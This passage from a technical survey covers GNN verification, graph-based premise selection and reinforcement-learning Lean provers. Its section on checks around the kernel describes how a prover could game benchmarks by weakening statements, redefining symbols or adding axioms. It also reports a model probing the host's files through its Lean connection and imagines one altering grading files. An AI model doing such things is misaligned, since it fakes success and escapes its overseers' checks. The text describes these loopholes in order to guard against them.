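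*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a knowledge graph whose nodes include people, animals, legs and furs, and whose links mean "has". Someone has trained a GNN to recognise the dogs and wants to know whether every node it recognises as a dog is an animal. The method is to write the network's whole calculation as a logical formula, add the condition "and this node is not an animal", and search for a graph that satisfies both. Any such graph is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds for every graph.

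A toy network shows how this works. Suppose it uses one round and answers "dog" when

```
2 · Animal(x)  +  (number of legs that x has)  ≥  6
```

where Animal(x) is 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. A four-legged animal scores exactly 6. A counterexample needs Animal(x) = 0 and a score of at least 6, and a long table with six legs will do. Now change the network so that it counts at most four legs, and lower the threshold to 5. Anything that isn't an animal scores at most 4, so there is no counterexample in a graph of any size.

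This property is weak because a network that never answers "dog" also has it. Chernobrovkin and colleagues therefore suggest also checking that the network can recognise a dog with three legs or fewer. The first toy network fails this second check because a three-legged animal scores only 5. The second network passes, but it also calls every four-legged cat a dog, which neither check rules out.

Translating a network into a formula is easy, even for a large network. The logic has symbols for constants, node features, the activation function, sums over neighbours and sums over all nodes, so the formula can follow the network's arithmetic step by step. The formula also has to follow the arithmetic of real computers, which store each number in a fixed number of bits. Networks that use this arithmetic are called *quantised*. Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that converting trained networks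 to 8-bit weights generally changed their accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) presents a search method for verifying quantised GNNs without readout. Its example is an imaginary social network in which an account's bot score is its number of messages per minute divided by 125. Every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute scores at least 0.8, so all such accounts meet a required score of 0.6. For a required score of 0.9, the method produced a counterexample, an account that sends exactly 100 messages per minute.

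### How hard the search is

A problem is in *PSPACE* if a program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with input size. The *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest in this class, and all known methods for them can take exponential time. Sälzer and colleagues proved that verifying quantised GNNs is PSPACE-complete if the activation function is ReLU or truncated ReLU. For other common activation functions, they proved only that the problem is in PSPACE.

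The search needs little memory, even though a counterexample can be a very large graph, because it never has to store the whole graph. It chooses values for one node and then creates that node's neighbours one at a time. After checking a neighbour and everything that neighbour depends on, it discards that part of the graph and keeps only its contribution to the sum. The number of rounds limits how deep the search goes, which also limits how much it must store at once.

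This method fails when the network has a global readout, because the sum over all nodes connects every part of the graph to every other part. Chernobrovkin and colleagues proved that the problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time on all inputs. Most researchers believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

The table compares these results with those Schwarzentruber summarises for idealised networks, which calculate with exact numbers. In each case, the question is whether the network outputs yes for at least one graph.

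| Network | Numbers | Graphs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU, no readout | exact | directed or undirected | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU, no readout | exact | directed | NEXPTIME-complete |
| ReLU, no readout | exact | undirected | undecidable |
| ReLU, no readout | quantised | directed | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU, with readout | quantised | directed | NEXPTIME-complete |
| ReLU, with readout, limited number of nodes | quantised | directed | NP-complete |

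Links run one way in a directed graph and both ways in an undirected graph. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case, as with Turing's halting problem. For ReLU networks on directed graphs, rounding the numbers makes verification easier because each node then has only finitely many possible values.

Limiting the number of nodes reduces the difficulty to *NP-complete*, the same level as the SAT problems in the previous section, but then the proof doesn't cover larger graphs. SAT solvers can, in practice, handle many large problems despite this difficulty, but GNN verifiers can't yet. The running time of a prototype built by Chernobrovkin and colleagues rose dramatically when they went from graphs with one node to graphs with two.

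With quantised numbers, the order of addition can change the result. If the largest number available is 3 and anything above it becomes 3, then (3 + 1) − 1 is 2, but 3 + (1 − 1) is 3. The readout proof assumes that the network adds the values in one fixed order. A program that uses a different order may give an output that the proof doesn't cover, so the order of addition belongs in the trusted base.

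An engineer can fix one graph and ask whether small changes in its numbers could alter the answer. This is much more practical than considering all graphs. In the three-node example above, suppose A starts between 0 and 0.1, and B and C each start between 0.9 and 1.1. After the first round, A is between 3.3 and 4.4. ReLU keeps B and C from going below 0, so A ends the second round at 3.3 or more. The answer at A is therefore yes for every combination of starting values in these ranges.

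*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) presents GNNV, a tool that applies a more precise version of this calculation and also lets the values on the links vary. GNNV may overestimate the range of possible outputs, so it can fail to prove a true property, but it won't prove a false one. The paper reports high success rates on models of power systems. GNNV doesn't yet handle changes to the graph itself, such as a power line going out of service.

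### Rules behind each prediction

A verified property limits what a network can do, but a user may also want to know why it made a particular prediction. In 2022, David Tena Cucala and colleagues developed a method that gives explanations a person can check, for some GNNs that add missing facts to a knowledge graph. It requires a restricted design, the *monotonic GNN*, in which the weights can't be negative, so new facts can raise a score but never lower it.

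Suppose a small network of this kind predicts which animals are cats. It adds 1.0 if the animal has a parent that is a cat, 0.8 if it lives with a cat and 0.3 if it is a pet, and it answers "cat" when the total is at least 1. A second cat in the house adds nothing, because the network takes the largest value among the neighbours instead of their sum. To extract the rules, a program can list the possible combinations of facts and run the network on each. Two combinations reach the threshold without any unnecessary facts:

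```
if y is a parent of x and y is a cat, then x is a cat
if x is a pet, x lives with y and y is a cat, then x is a cat
```

These rules are *faithful* to the network, meaning they give exactly the same predictions on every graph. If the network predicts that Misty is a cat, one of the rules and a few facts about Misty form a certificate for that prediction, which anyone can check without looking at the weights. The certificate doesn't show that the rule is true, but a reader can see that the second rule is bad, because dogs live with cats too, far more easily than from a table of weights. In a larger network, the number of combinations to test can become enormous.

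The rules are reliable because the network cannot have negative weights. If it subtracted 0.5 for barking, a barking pet that lives with a cat would score 0.6, and the network would correctly output no. The second rule would then no longer describe the network accurately, because the rule makes no exception for barking.

The restriction also reduces accuracy here. A monotonic network can't learn the exception "unless it barks", so it has to either call some dogs cats or give up the second rule and miss the cats that no other rule covers. Nor can it learn rules that depend on something being absent, such as an animal having no owner, or on an upper limit, such as having at most two legs. The loss depends on how common such cases are in the data. It may be small for many knowledge graphs, because they leave out so many true facts that a missing fact is poor evidence that the fact is false.

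## Experiments: graph networks that guide proof search

A graph network that is often wrong can still help find proofs, because a proof checker catches its mistakes. Suppose a network suggests proving that Misty is a mammal from "every dog is a mammal". Lean rejects the step, since nothing shows that Misty is a dog, and the search program tries the next suggestion. The bad suggestion wastes some time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

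Search programs need suggestions because theorem libraries are so large. If each step could cite any one of Mathlib's nearly 300,000 theorems, there would be about 27 quadrillion ways to choose the facts for three steps. A list of 20 candidates per step reduces that to 8,000. The quality of premise selection matters a great deal because the list may leave out a fact the proof needs.

### Turning a formula into a graph

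Early systems treated premise selection as a yes-or-no question about each fact, as *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) explains. Most of them read formulas as text. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, turned each formula into a graph instead. Their system, FormulaNet, starts with a tree that shows how the symbols fit together. It merges all copies of a variable into one node and links that node to the "for every" or "there is" that introduces the variable. Finally, it replaces the variable's name with a standard label. For "every cat is a mammal", or `∀ x, Cat x → Mammal x`, the result is:

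```
        ∀ ────────┐
        │         │
        →         │
      ┌─┴──┐      │
     Cat  Mammal  │
      └─┬──┘      │
       VAR ───────┘
```

Renaming a variable from x to y doesn't change a formula's graph. However, "every cat is a mammal" and "every mammal is a cat" also have the same graph, because the links don't show which side of the arrow comes first. The full version of FormulaNet therefore also uses the order of each symbol's inputs, which raised its accuracy by about one percentage point.

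Wang and colleagues tested FormulaNet on HolStep, a dataset of about 2.2 million conjecture-statement pairs from the proof assistant HOL Light. The network has to decide whether each statement is useful for proving the conjecture it is paired with. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best earlier networks reached 83%, and FormulaNet reached 90.3%.

Replacing variable names with a standard label made the network more robust to renaming. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the variable names in the test formulas, the accuracy of a network trained on trees with the original names fell from 89.7% to 82.3%, while the basic version of FormulaNet stayed at 89.9%.

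Much of the accuracy didn't depend on structure, though. With no rounds of message passing, the network received only an unordered collection of symbols and still scored 81.5%. Removing the conjecture also made little difference, since a version that received only the statement scored 90.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which fewer than 1% of the statements are useful for one conjecture and useless for another. The test therefore mostly measured whether a network can recognise generally useful statements, so it is weak evidence that a network can find the right ones for a particular theorem.

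### Counting proofs instead of correct guesses

Paliwal, Loos and colleagues (2019) used a more demanding test in *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving*. At each step of a search, their network chose the five most promising of 41 tactics and the 20 most promising facts from a library of 19,262. HOL Light then tried them. With 12 rounds of message passing, the system proved 49.95% of 3,225 theorems that were not in its training data. With no rounds it proved 40.86%, so the structure of the formulas added about nine percentage points. An earlier system that read formulas as text had proved 32.65%. The 49.95% figure is the best of 40 results on the same theorems, so it probably slightly overstates the system's performance.

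How the graph was drawn mattered as much as using one. The best version merged every repeated expression, which shrank the graph of "∀ x, x = x" from 27 nodes to 15. Merging only the symbols at the ends of the tree lowered the result to 30.51%, well below the system's result with no message passing.

Hiding the variable names also lowered the success rate, from 49.95% to 37.36%. Paliwal and colleagues concluded that the names people choose are informative. For example, mathematicians tend to write n for a whole number and f for a function. A network that relies on such conventions may do worse in a library that follows different ones, as the FormulaNet test with shuffled names suggests.

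Even in the best version, only 38.6% of the attempted tactics worked. The search program ignored the others, so they wasted time but did not affect the validity of any finished proof. Graph networks have also helped fully automatic provers. *Improving Graph Neural Network Representations of Logical Formulae with Subgraph Pooling* (2019) reports that E, a well-established prover, found 61.6% more proofs in a large library when a graph network selected its premises.

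### Using the links between theorems

A *dependency graph* covers a whole library instead of one formula. Each node is a theorem or definition, and each link shows that one mentions or uses another. Such a graph might reveal a useful lemma that doesn't resemble the goal but appears in the proofs of theorems similar to it.

Researchers usually measure premise selection by *recall at k*, the share of the needed facts that appear among the first k suggestions. Suppose a recorded proof uses four library facts, and a selector ranks them 2nd, 3rd, 9th and 40th. Its recall is 0% at k = 1, 75% at k = 10, and 100% at k = 100. Recall can understate how useful the suggestions are, because a theorem may have another proof that uses different facts, and suggesting those facts doesn't raise the score.

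Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, added a dependency graph to ReProver, a selector that works from text alone. ReProver converts the current goal and its assumptions into a list of numbers, does the same for every fact in the library, and ranks the facts by how well their lists match the goal's. The researchers used these lists as the starting values for a GNN on a graph of 180,907 Mathlib entries. The GNN has separate weights for links from an entry's assumptions and links from its conclusion. The researchers left links from proofs out of training so that the network couldn't memorise the answers. The current goal joins the graph as a temporary node, linked to the entries it mentions.

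On the LeanDojo benchmark, which is also based on Mathlib, recall at 10 rose from 39.60% to 50.33%, and recall at 1 rose from 13.42% to 18.31%. Every measure improved by more than 25% relative to ReProver.

The graph may not be the reason for these results, which came from averaging six trained networks. With a single network, recall at 10 was 48.70% with the full graph, but rose to 50.13% without the links between goals and library entries and to 49.98% without the links among library entries. Petrovčič and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may instead come from their training method, which compared each correct fact with every other fact in the library. They removed only one set of links at a time, so the comparison doesn't show what the same training would achieve with no graph. They also didn't test whether the better rankings led to more proofs.

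Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported a larger effect with a selector called DAPS. For each candidate fact, DAPS combines the text with information about entries up to two links away, such as their type and their distance from the candidate. It is trained to rank all the facts from a proof highly as a group. On theorems from files not seen in training, DAPS had a recall at 16 of 78.74%, compared with 67.33% for LeanHammer, a strong text-based selector that Chen and colleagues retrained on the same data. On competition-style problems, recall was 13.84% for DAPS and 1.98% for LeanHammer, so DAPS still missed about six facts in seven.

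When Chen and colleagues replaced the real links with random ones, recall at 32 on the unseen files fell from 89.31% to 32.61%. That drop may overstate the graph's value, because wrong links can do damage of their own. Removing the graph component altogether left DAPS at 43.85%, but LeanHammer reached 77.84% from text alone, so DAPS without its graph is a poor stand-in for a good text-based selector. The full model's 11-point lead over LeanHammer is a better guide to what the graph might add, though some of that lead may come from the training method. Switching to a standard method that rewards one correct fact at a time lowered DAPS's score by 33 points.

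A dependency graph can also be useful without a GNN. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary text search and then applied *personalised PageRank*, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. The method works like a random walk that starts at one of the search results. At each step, the walk either follows a link to something the current entry depends on or jumps back to one of the search results. An entry's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

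Suppose the text search finds theorems A and B. A depends on lemmas C and D, while B depends only on C, and the lemmas depend on nothing. If the walk jumps back half the time from A and B, and always from C and D, it spends a quarter of its time at C and a twelfth at D. C scores higher than D because both theorems depend on it, even if its wording has nothing in common with the query. A language model then compares the high-scoring entries with the query to produce the final ranking.

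In a test with 810 queries, each with one correct answer, the answer was among the first 100 suggestions 94.7% of the time. LeanSearch v2, which uses a similar text search but doesn't follow the links, included the answer in its first 100 suggestions 82.7% of the time.

### Did better retrieval lead to more proofs?

Chen and colleagues gave the first 16 suggestions from various selectors to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a language model that writes whole Lean proofs, and counted how many competition problems from the miniF2F set it solved within four attempts. Besides the selectors above, they tested MePo, which uses hand-written rules, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose text model. The recall figures come from separate tests on library theorems and competition-style problems.

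| Selector | Recall at 16, library | Recall at 16, competition | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 49.90% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 6.74% | 0.24% | 51.84% |
| MePo | 7.98% | 0.53% | 50.60% |
| ReProver | 32.32% | 0.75% | 50.01% |
| LeanHammer | 67.33% | 1.98% | 48.93% |
| DAPS | 78.74% | 13.84% | 54.03% |

DAPS came first in every column, but among the other selectors, higher recall didn't lead to more proofs. LeanHammer had ten times the recall of Qwen3-Embedding-8B on library theorems, yet the prover did worse with LeanHammer's suggestions than with none. With another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, LeanHammer's suggestions gave the best result after four attempts, though all the selectors were within two points of each other. Chen and colleagues point out that neither prover's training included lists of suggested facts, so better training might produce larger gains.

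Xu and colleagues let their prover, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ask for facts as it needed them. It had up to 32 attempts at each of 210 problems and received Lean's error messages after every failure. In the simpler mode it searched the library only after a failed attempt. In the planning mode it also broke the theorem down into separate queries before it began. Some runs added a record of repeated failures. The table shows the number of problems solved:

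| Search mode | Failure record | No search | LeanSearch v2 | Graph search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | no | 94 | 136 | 143 |
| simple | yes | 99 | 134 | 142 |
| planning | no | 94 | 145 | 143 |
| planning | yes | 99 | 142 | 151 |

Being able to search the library made by far the biggest difference. Following the links raised the total by seven or eight problems in the simple mode. In the planning mode, it lowered the total by two without the failure record and raised it by nine with the record. Some of this may be chance, since adding the failure record should have helped LeanSearch v2 but lowered its totals by two or three problems.

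The graph's clearest benefit was that proofs took fewer attempts. In the simple mode, which keeps no failure record, graph search led to proofs of 69 out of 100 graduate-level algebra problems within 16 attempts, compared with 61 for LeanSearch v2. After 32 attempts, the totals were 71 and 70.

The gain also depends on the type of problem. In the same mode, LeanSearch v2 raised the number of algebra problems solved from 47 to 70, but the number of olympiad problems solved only from 24 to 27 out of 60. Olympiad problems need little specialist knowledge by design, so access to more library facts probably helps less with them.

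This may partly explain the weak results in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026), which tested provers on all 488 miniF2F problems. Its graph also differed from a dependency graph, which records what a statement or proof actually uses. It contained only 364 basic theorems and definitions, and a language model had proposed the links between them, such as "generalises" or "is analogous to". The provers received the relevant part of the graph before their first attempt and had 32 attempts in all.

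| Prover | Solved without graph | Solved with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 48 |
| Goedel-8B | 205 | 219 |
| Goedel-32B | 237 | 234 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 | 358 |

Only the gain for Goedel-8B and the loss for Qwen3-32B were statistically significant. The Goedel models are Qwen3 models with further training on Lean proofs. This training added at least 33 percentage points in every comparison, while no form of added knowledge improved any model by more than three points. Nabi and colleagues compare the losses to those seen in question answering, where extra material can hurt a model that can already answer correctly without it. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-32B well, which solved few problems on its own and still lost the most.

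They also tried a simple search of Mathlib by name, which never raised a model's total, and a combination of this search and the graph. But different kinds of help led to different proofs. Goedel-8B solved 27 more problems when its 32 attempts were split evenly among the four conditions (no help, graph, name search and both) than when it made all 32 without help. A user doesn't have to predict which condition will work on a given problem, because they can try all four and keep any proof that Lean accepts.

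### Verdicts without a certificate

A network can also solve a problem directly instead of guiding a search. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a message-passing network, NeuroSAT, to predict whether the conditions in a SAT problem can all be met. The training data gave only the correct yes or no for each problem, but the network also learned to find assignments that met the conditions. It could solve problems much larger than those in its training data by running for more rounds, although it performed much worse than the best conventional solvers.

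*Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) notes that NeuroSAT doesn't output an assignment directly. Users have to decode one from the network's internal numbers, but they can then check it against the conditions without relying on the network's accuracy.

When NeuroSAT predicts "unsatisfiable", the only evidence is its score. It might classify the earlier example with four conditions on a and b correctly, but it wouldn't produce the three-step resolution proof. Failing to decode a satisfying assignment wouldn't prove that the problem is unsatisfiable either, because the network could have missed one.

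An engineer can get a certificate in both cases by using a network to guide a conventional solver. Paliwal and colleagues cite work of this kind by Daniel Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner. The solver can still write a proof log, so poor guidance may slow it down but doesn't prevent anyone from checking its answer.

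## Experiments: language models trained against a proof checker

A proof checker can also help train the model that writes the proofs. It determines whether each attempt worked, so the model can practise on far more problems than people could grade by hand.

### Learning from accepted proofs

A problem from the 1988 Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, shows how this works. Contestants had to show that, for any whole numbers a and b above 1, the product ab equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. The proof only has to supply suitable values. Suppose a model first tries x = a, y = b and z = 1. Lean rejects this because when a and b are both 2, the formula gives 9 instead of 4. If a later attempt uses x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, the formula simplifies to ab and Lean accepts the proof.

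*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In theorem proving, the reward usually depends only on whether the model completes a proof, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains. The reward might be 1 for a proof the checker accepts and 0 for anything else. In a related method, *expert iteration*, researchers collect the accepted proofs, train the model on them, and repeat with the improved model.

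If the model finds the right values in 2% of its attempts, Lean accepts about 200 of every 10,000, and training on those makes the model more likely to choose the right values next time. The model learns little from a problem it solves almost every time, and nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt at it earns 0. Researchers therefore introduce harder problems as the model improves.

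A checker also makes it worthwhile to attempt the same problem many times. At a 2% success rate, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker identifies any that are correct. Without a checker, someone would have to find a couple of correct proofs among nearly a hundred incorrect ones. If training raises the success rate to 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance.

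This calculation applies to a single problem. A model that averages 2% across a benchmark might solve the same 2% of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Researchers usually report *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model's score at k = 1,000 is a poor guide to its score at k = 1.

### AlphaProof

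In 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself to play chess and Go. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove a formal statement by searching over possible proof steps in Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), training the language model on each verified proof helped it solve harder problems.

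The main obstacle was a shortage of formal problems to train on. DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate around a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the training set at 80 million problems, which suggests each original had many formal versions.

Translation errors did less harm in training than they would elsewhere. If an error turned a true statement into a false one, AlphaProof could still learn from disproving it, because Lean checked the disproof against the formal statement as written. The formal versions of the olympiad problems had to match the originals, so people translated them by hand.

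AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a problem, tried to prove them, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. This is called *test-time reinforcement learning*. For the Putnam problem above, one useful variation would fix b at 2. The solution is then x = a − 1, y = 1 and z = 1, which is a good hint for the general case.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points.

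Contestants had two 4.5-hour sessions, while DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some problems. DeepMind's announcement did not include the number of chips used, so the result is evidence of what the method can solve but not of how efficiently it does so. DeepMind's researchers published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), they acknowledged that the method has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

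### Open provers and graduate algebra

Many later provers write a whole proof at once instead of searching step by step. Two of the best known, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, are open models, which other researchers can run. They work out a proof in ordinary language first, then write it in Lean. By late 2025, the best models of this type were solving nearly all of miniF2F, the set of competition problems from the previous section.

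In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether this skill carried over to more abstract mathematics. Their benchmark has three sets of algebra problems: FATE-M from undergraduate textbooks, FATE-H at the level of honours or graduate exams, and FATE-X at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. Each model had 64 attempts per problem. The table also includes two general-purpose reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

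| Model | FATE-M (150 problems) | FATE-H (100) | FATE-X (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 62.7% | 3% | 0% |
| o3 | 51.3% | 3% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48.7% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |

Each model failed all 6,400 of its attempts on FATE-X. A model with an average success rate of even 0.05% would probably have found at least one proof.

PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they attempted and 21% of the FATE-X problems, with 2.5 hours for five problems. Their task was easier than the models' because they wrote in ordinary language instead of Lean. Jiang and colleagues also had experts mark the models' ordinary-language reasoning, which was correct much more often than their Lean proofs. The most common errors in the Lean proofs were citing Mathlib facts that don't exist and making mistakes in Lean itself.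 Mathlib also lacked definitions used in 38% of the FATE-X problems, so a model had to prove even basic facts about them. The low scores therefore partly measure how well the models knew Lean and its library.

These results date from November 2025, and newer systems are probably much better. In the graph-search experiment from the previous section, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2026, proved 70 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems using an ordinary text search.

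### PutnamBench, from under 1% to a full score

In *PutnamBench*, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) published formal versions of hundreds of Putnam problems, including 672 in Lean. Together, the methods they tried solved less than 1% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote a correct proof of the 1988 problem above, but it solved only one problem in Lean with ten attempts at each.

Scores then rose quickly. In the table, the January 2026 results come from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The August result comes from *Aleph prover* (2026), in which Logical Intelligence reports on its own system, but the developer submitted the proofs to the benchmark's authors for verification.

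| System | Leaderboard date | Solved (of 672) | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | January 2026 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | January 2026 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Hilbert | January 2026 | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | January 2026 | 581 | 10 GPU-days |
| Aleph Prover | January 2026 | 500 | limit of $100 |
| Aleph Prover | January 2026 | 637 | limit of $400 |
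| Aleph Prover | January 2026 | 668 | limit of $1,400 |
| Aleph Prover | 25 August 2026 | 672 | $74 on average, $1,469 at most |

By 30 September, five systems had full scores on PutnamBench, according to the leaderboard entry in *Numina Fuse* (2026). About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Four of the systems, including Aleph, solved an easier version of the benchmark in which the formal statement already contains the answer. The fifth, Midas Prover, solved all 672 problems without being given the answers. PutnamBench scores can therefore no longer distinguish between the best systems, although their costs still might.

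The budgets in the table are hard to compare because "attempt" means different things for different systems. FATE's 64 attempts were separate tries at a whole proof. Aleph launched each problem once per run, but it called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and at most 37,061 times. Its proofs averaged 18 lemmas and theorems and 924 lines.

Dividing a proof into lemmas can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to find it. Suppose a proof needs 18 lemmas, and each attempt at a lemma succeeds half the time. A model that writes the whole proof at once gets all 18 right about once in 262,000 attempts. If it can keep each lemma that Lean accepts and retry only the others, it needs about 36 attempts at single lemmas on average. Lean's error messages also show which part of a proof failed, so a system can repair only that part.

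Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that models could not have seen the answers in training, because nobody had written formal proofs of these problems. But ordinary-language solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available, and a model that has memorized one only has to translate it. The December 2025 competition was a better test because its problems were new. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. It took 110 minutes and processed 7 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) to solve the first problem. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, while Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

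### Research mathematics and general-purpose models

The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* covers a harder benchmark called lean-eval. Most of its problems are theorems that mathematicians have proved but are difficult to prove in Lean. The organisers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the problems when the benchmark launched. By 23 November 2026, the leading system, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems. The leaderboard ranks systems by problems solved, not cost, so this score has no fixed attempt budget.

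One of the solved problems is a 2013 theorem about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. A team called Humanfia proved it in Lean with three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The team's software repeatedly split the theorem into smaller statements, which the models proved in parallel. The finished proof filled 5,271 files. It followed the published proof, so it is better evidence of AI systems' ability to formalise known mathematics than of their ability to discover new proofs.

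Open conjectures test discovery more directly, since they have no published solution that a model could have memorized. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 of them, stated in Lean. *OEIS Open* (2026) lets an AI agent prove or disprove each conjecture, with limits of $50 and 72 hours of working time on the full set.

Experiments with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, suggest that specially trained provers may be becoming less important. The full system keeps a collection of unfinished proofs, which Gemini 3.1 Pro revises using feedback from Lean. Gemini can also call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reported in May 2026 that this system proved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. A much simpler version, in which Gemini only wrote proofs and read Lean's error messages, later proved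 the same nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

That comparison favours the simple version because the researchers already knew that these nine problems were solvable, so it doesn't show that the simple version would have found nine proofs among all 353. It also doesn't show that training against a checker is unnecessary, because Gemini's own training may have included it.

Cost comparisons can also hide failures. *h1* (2026) compares a newer prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems. The main cost comparison omits one of them because every h1 attempt at it hit Lean's time limit, so there was no successful proof to price.

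### Checks around the kernel

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement matches the one in the benchmark. In the 1988 problem, a model could change "for any a and b" to "for some a and b" and prove the easier claim. Lean would accept the proof, and a benchmark that relied only on Lean's check would count the problem as solved.

FATE therefore compares the text of the submitted theorem and definitions with the original. It also rejects any proof that contains `sorry`. But comparing the theorem's text may not be enough, because an earlier line in the file can redefine a symbol such as the plus sign.

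Lean-eval guards against this with Comparator. The full check, which Humanfia describes on Lean's leaderboard, also runs the proof through the official kernel and the independent checker nanoda, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this rule, a model could declare the required theorem as a new axiom and then cite that axiom as the proof.

Such checks matter even more in training than in a one-off test. A false statement has no valid proof, so a model can earn a reward for proving one only by exploiting a loophole. Even if the model finds the loophole by accident once in 10,000 attempts, training will make the model more likely to use it again.

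Models also sometimes use their tools in unintended ways. In the *h1* experiments, the model tried to explore the computer's files through its connection to Lean. The researchers isolated that connection and told the model so, to stop it from wasting its budget. The model may only have been looking for useful library files, but in a less careful set-up, a model might find stored solutions or change the files used to judge whether it has succeeded.

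### Skills the scores don't measure

A benchmark score depends on the benchmark's formal statements being correct, and Aleph reached its full score on PutnamBench only after 28 of them were corrected. Because people write these statements for the models, a system that solves all 672 problems has not shown that it can turn a new question into a correct formal statement. Lean-eval also doesn't assess whether the Lean code is readable or reusable, as its organisers point out.

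The scores are also weak evidence of how well a model reasons on tasks that have no checker. On the harder FATE problems, Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved more problems in Lean than the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1, but was less accurate in ordinary language and worse at reflecting on its own reasoning. Training for formal proofs may have weakened its other reasoning, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

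## Experiments: checking ordinary-language reasoning step by step with logic

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a question. This text is usually in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't process. Several research groups have built systems that translate the reasoning into logic one step at a time, so that a checker can test whether each step follows from what came before.

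### A bad step on the way to a true conclusion

Suppose a model receives five premises:

```
h1  Misty is a cat.
h2  Every cat is a mammal.
h3  Every mammal has a backbone.
h4  Every fish has a backbone.
h5  Every animal with a backbone has a heart.
```

It then writes: "Misty is a mammal, so Misty has a backbone. Fish have backbones, so Misty is a fish. Therefore Misty has a heart." A checking system splits this into four steps, records what each step uses, and translates each one into logic:

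| Step | Uses | In logic | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misty is a mammal | h1, h2 | Mammal(misty) | yes |
| 2. Misty has a backbone | step 1, h3 | Backbone(misty) | yes |
| 3. Misty is a fish | step 2, h4 | Fish(misty) | no |
| 4. Misty has a heart | step 3, h4, h5 | Heart(misty) | yes |

To check a step, a solver looks for a situation in which everything the step uses is true but its conclusion is false. The checker rejects step 3 because Misty and every fish could have backbones without Misty being a fish. It accepts step 4 because a fish would have a heart, but the dependency record shows that step 4 depends on the rejected step.

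Step 3 is *not established*, but the checker has not shown that it is false, because nothing in the five premises rules out a cat that is also a fish. With a sixth premise, "No mammal is a fish", the solver could prove that Misty isn't a fish, and step 3 would be *refuted*. A step also counts as not established if the checker runs out of time or if nobody can translate the step, and neither is evidence of a mistake.

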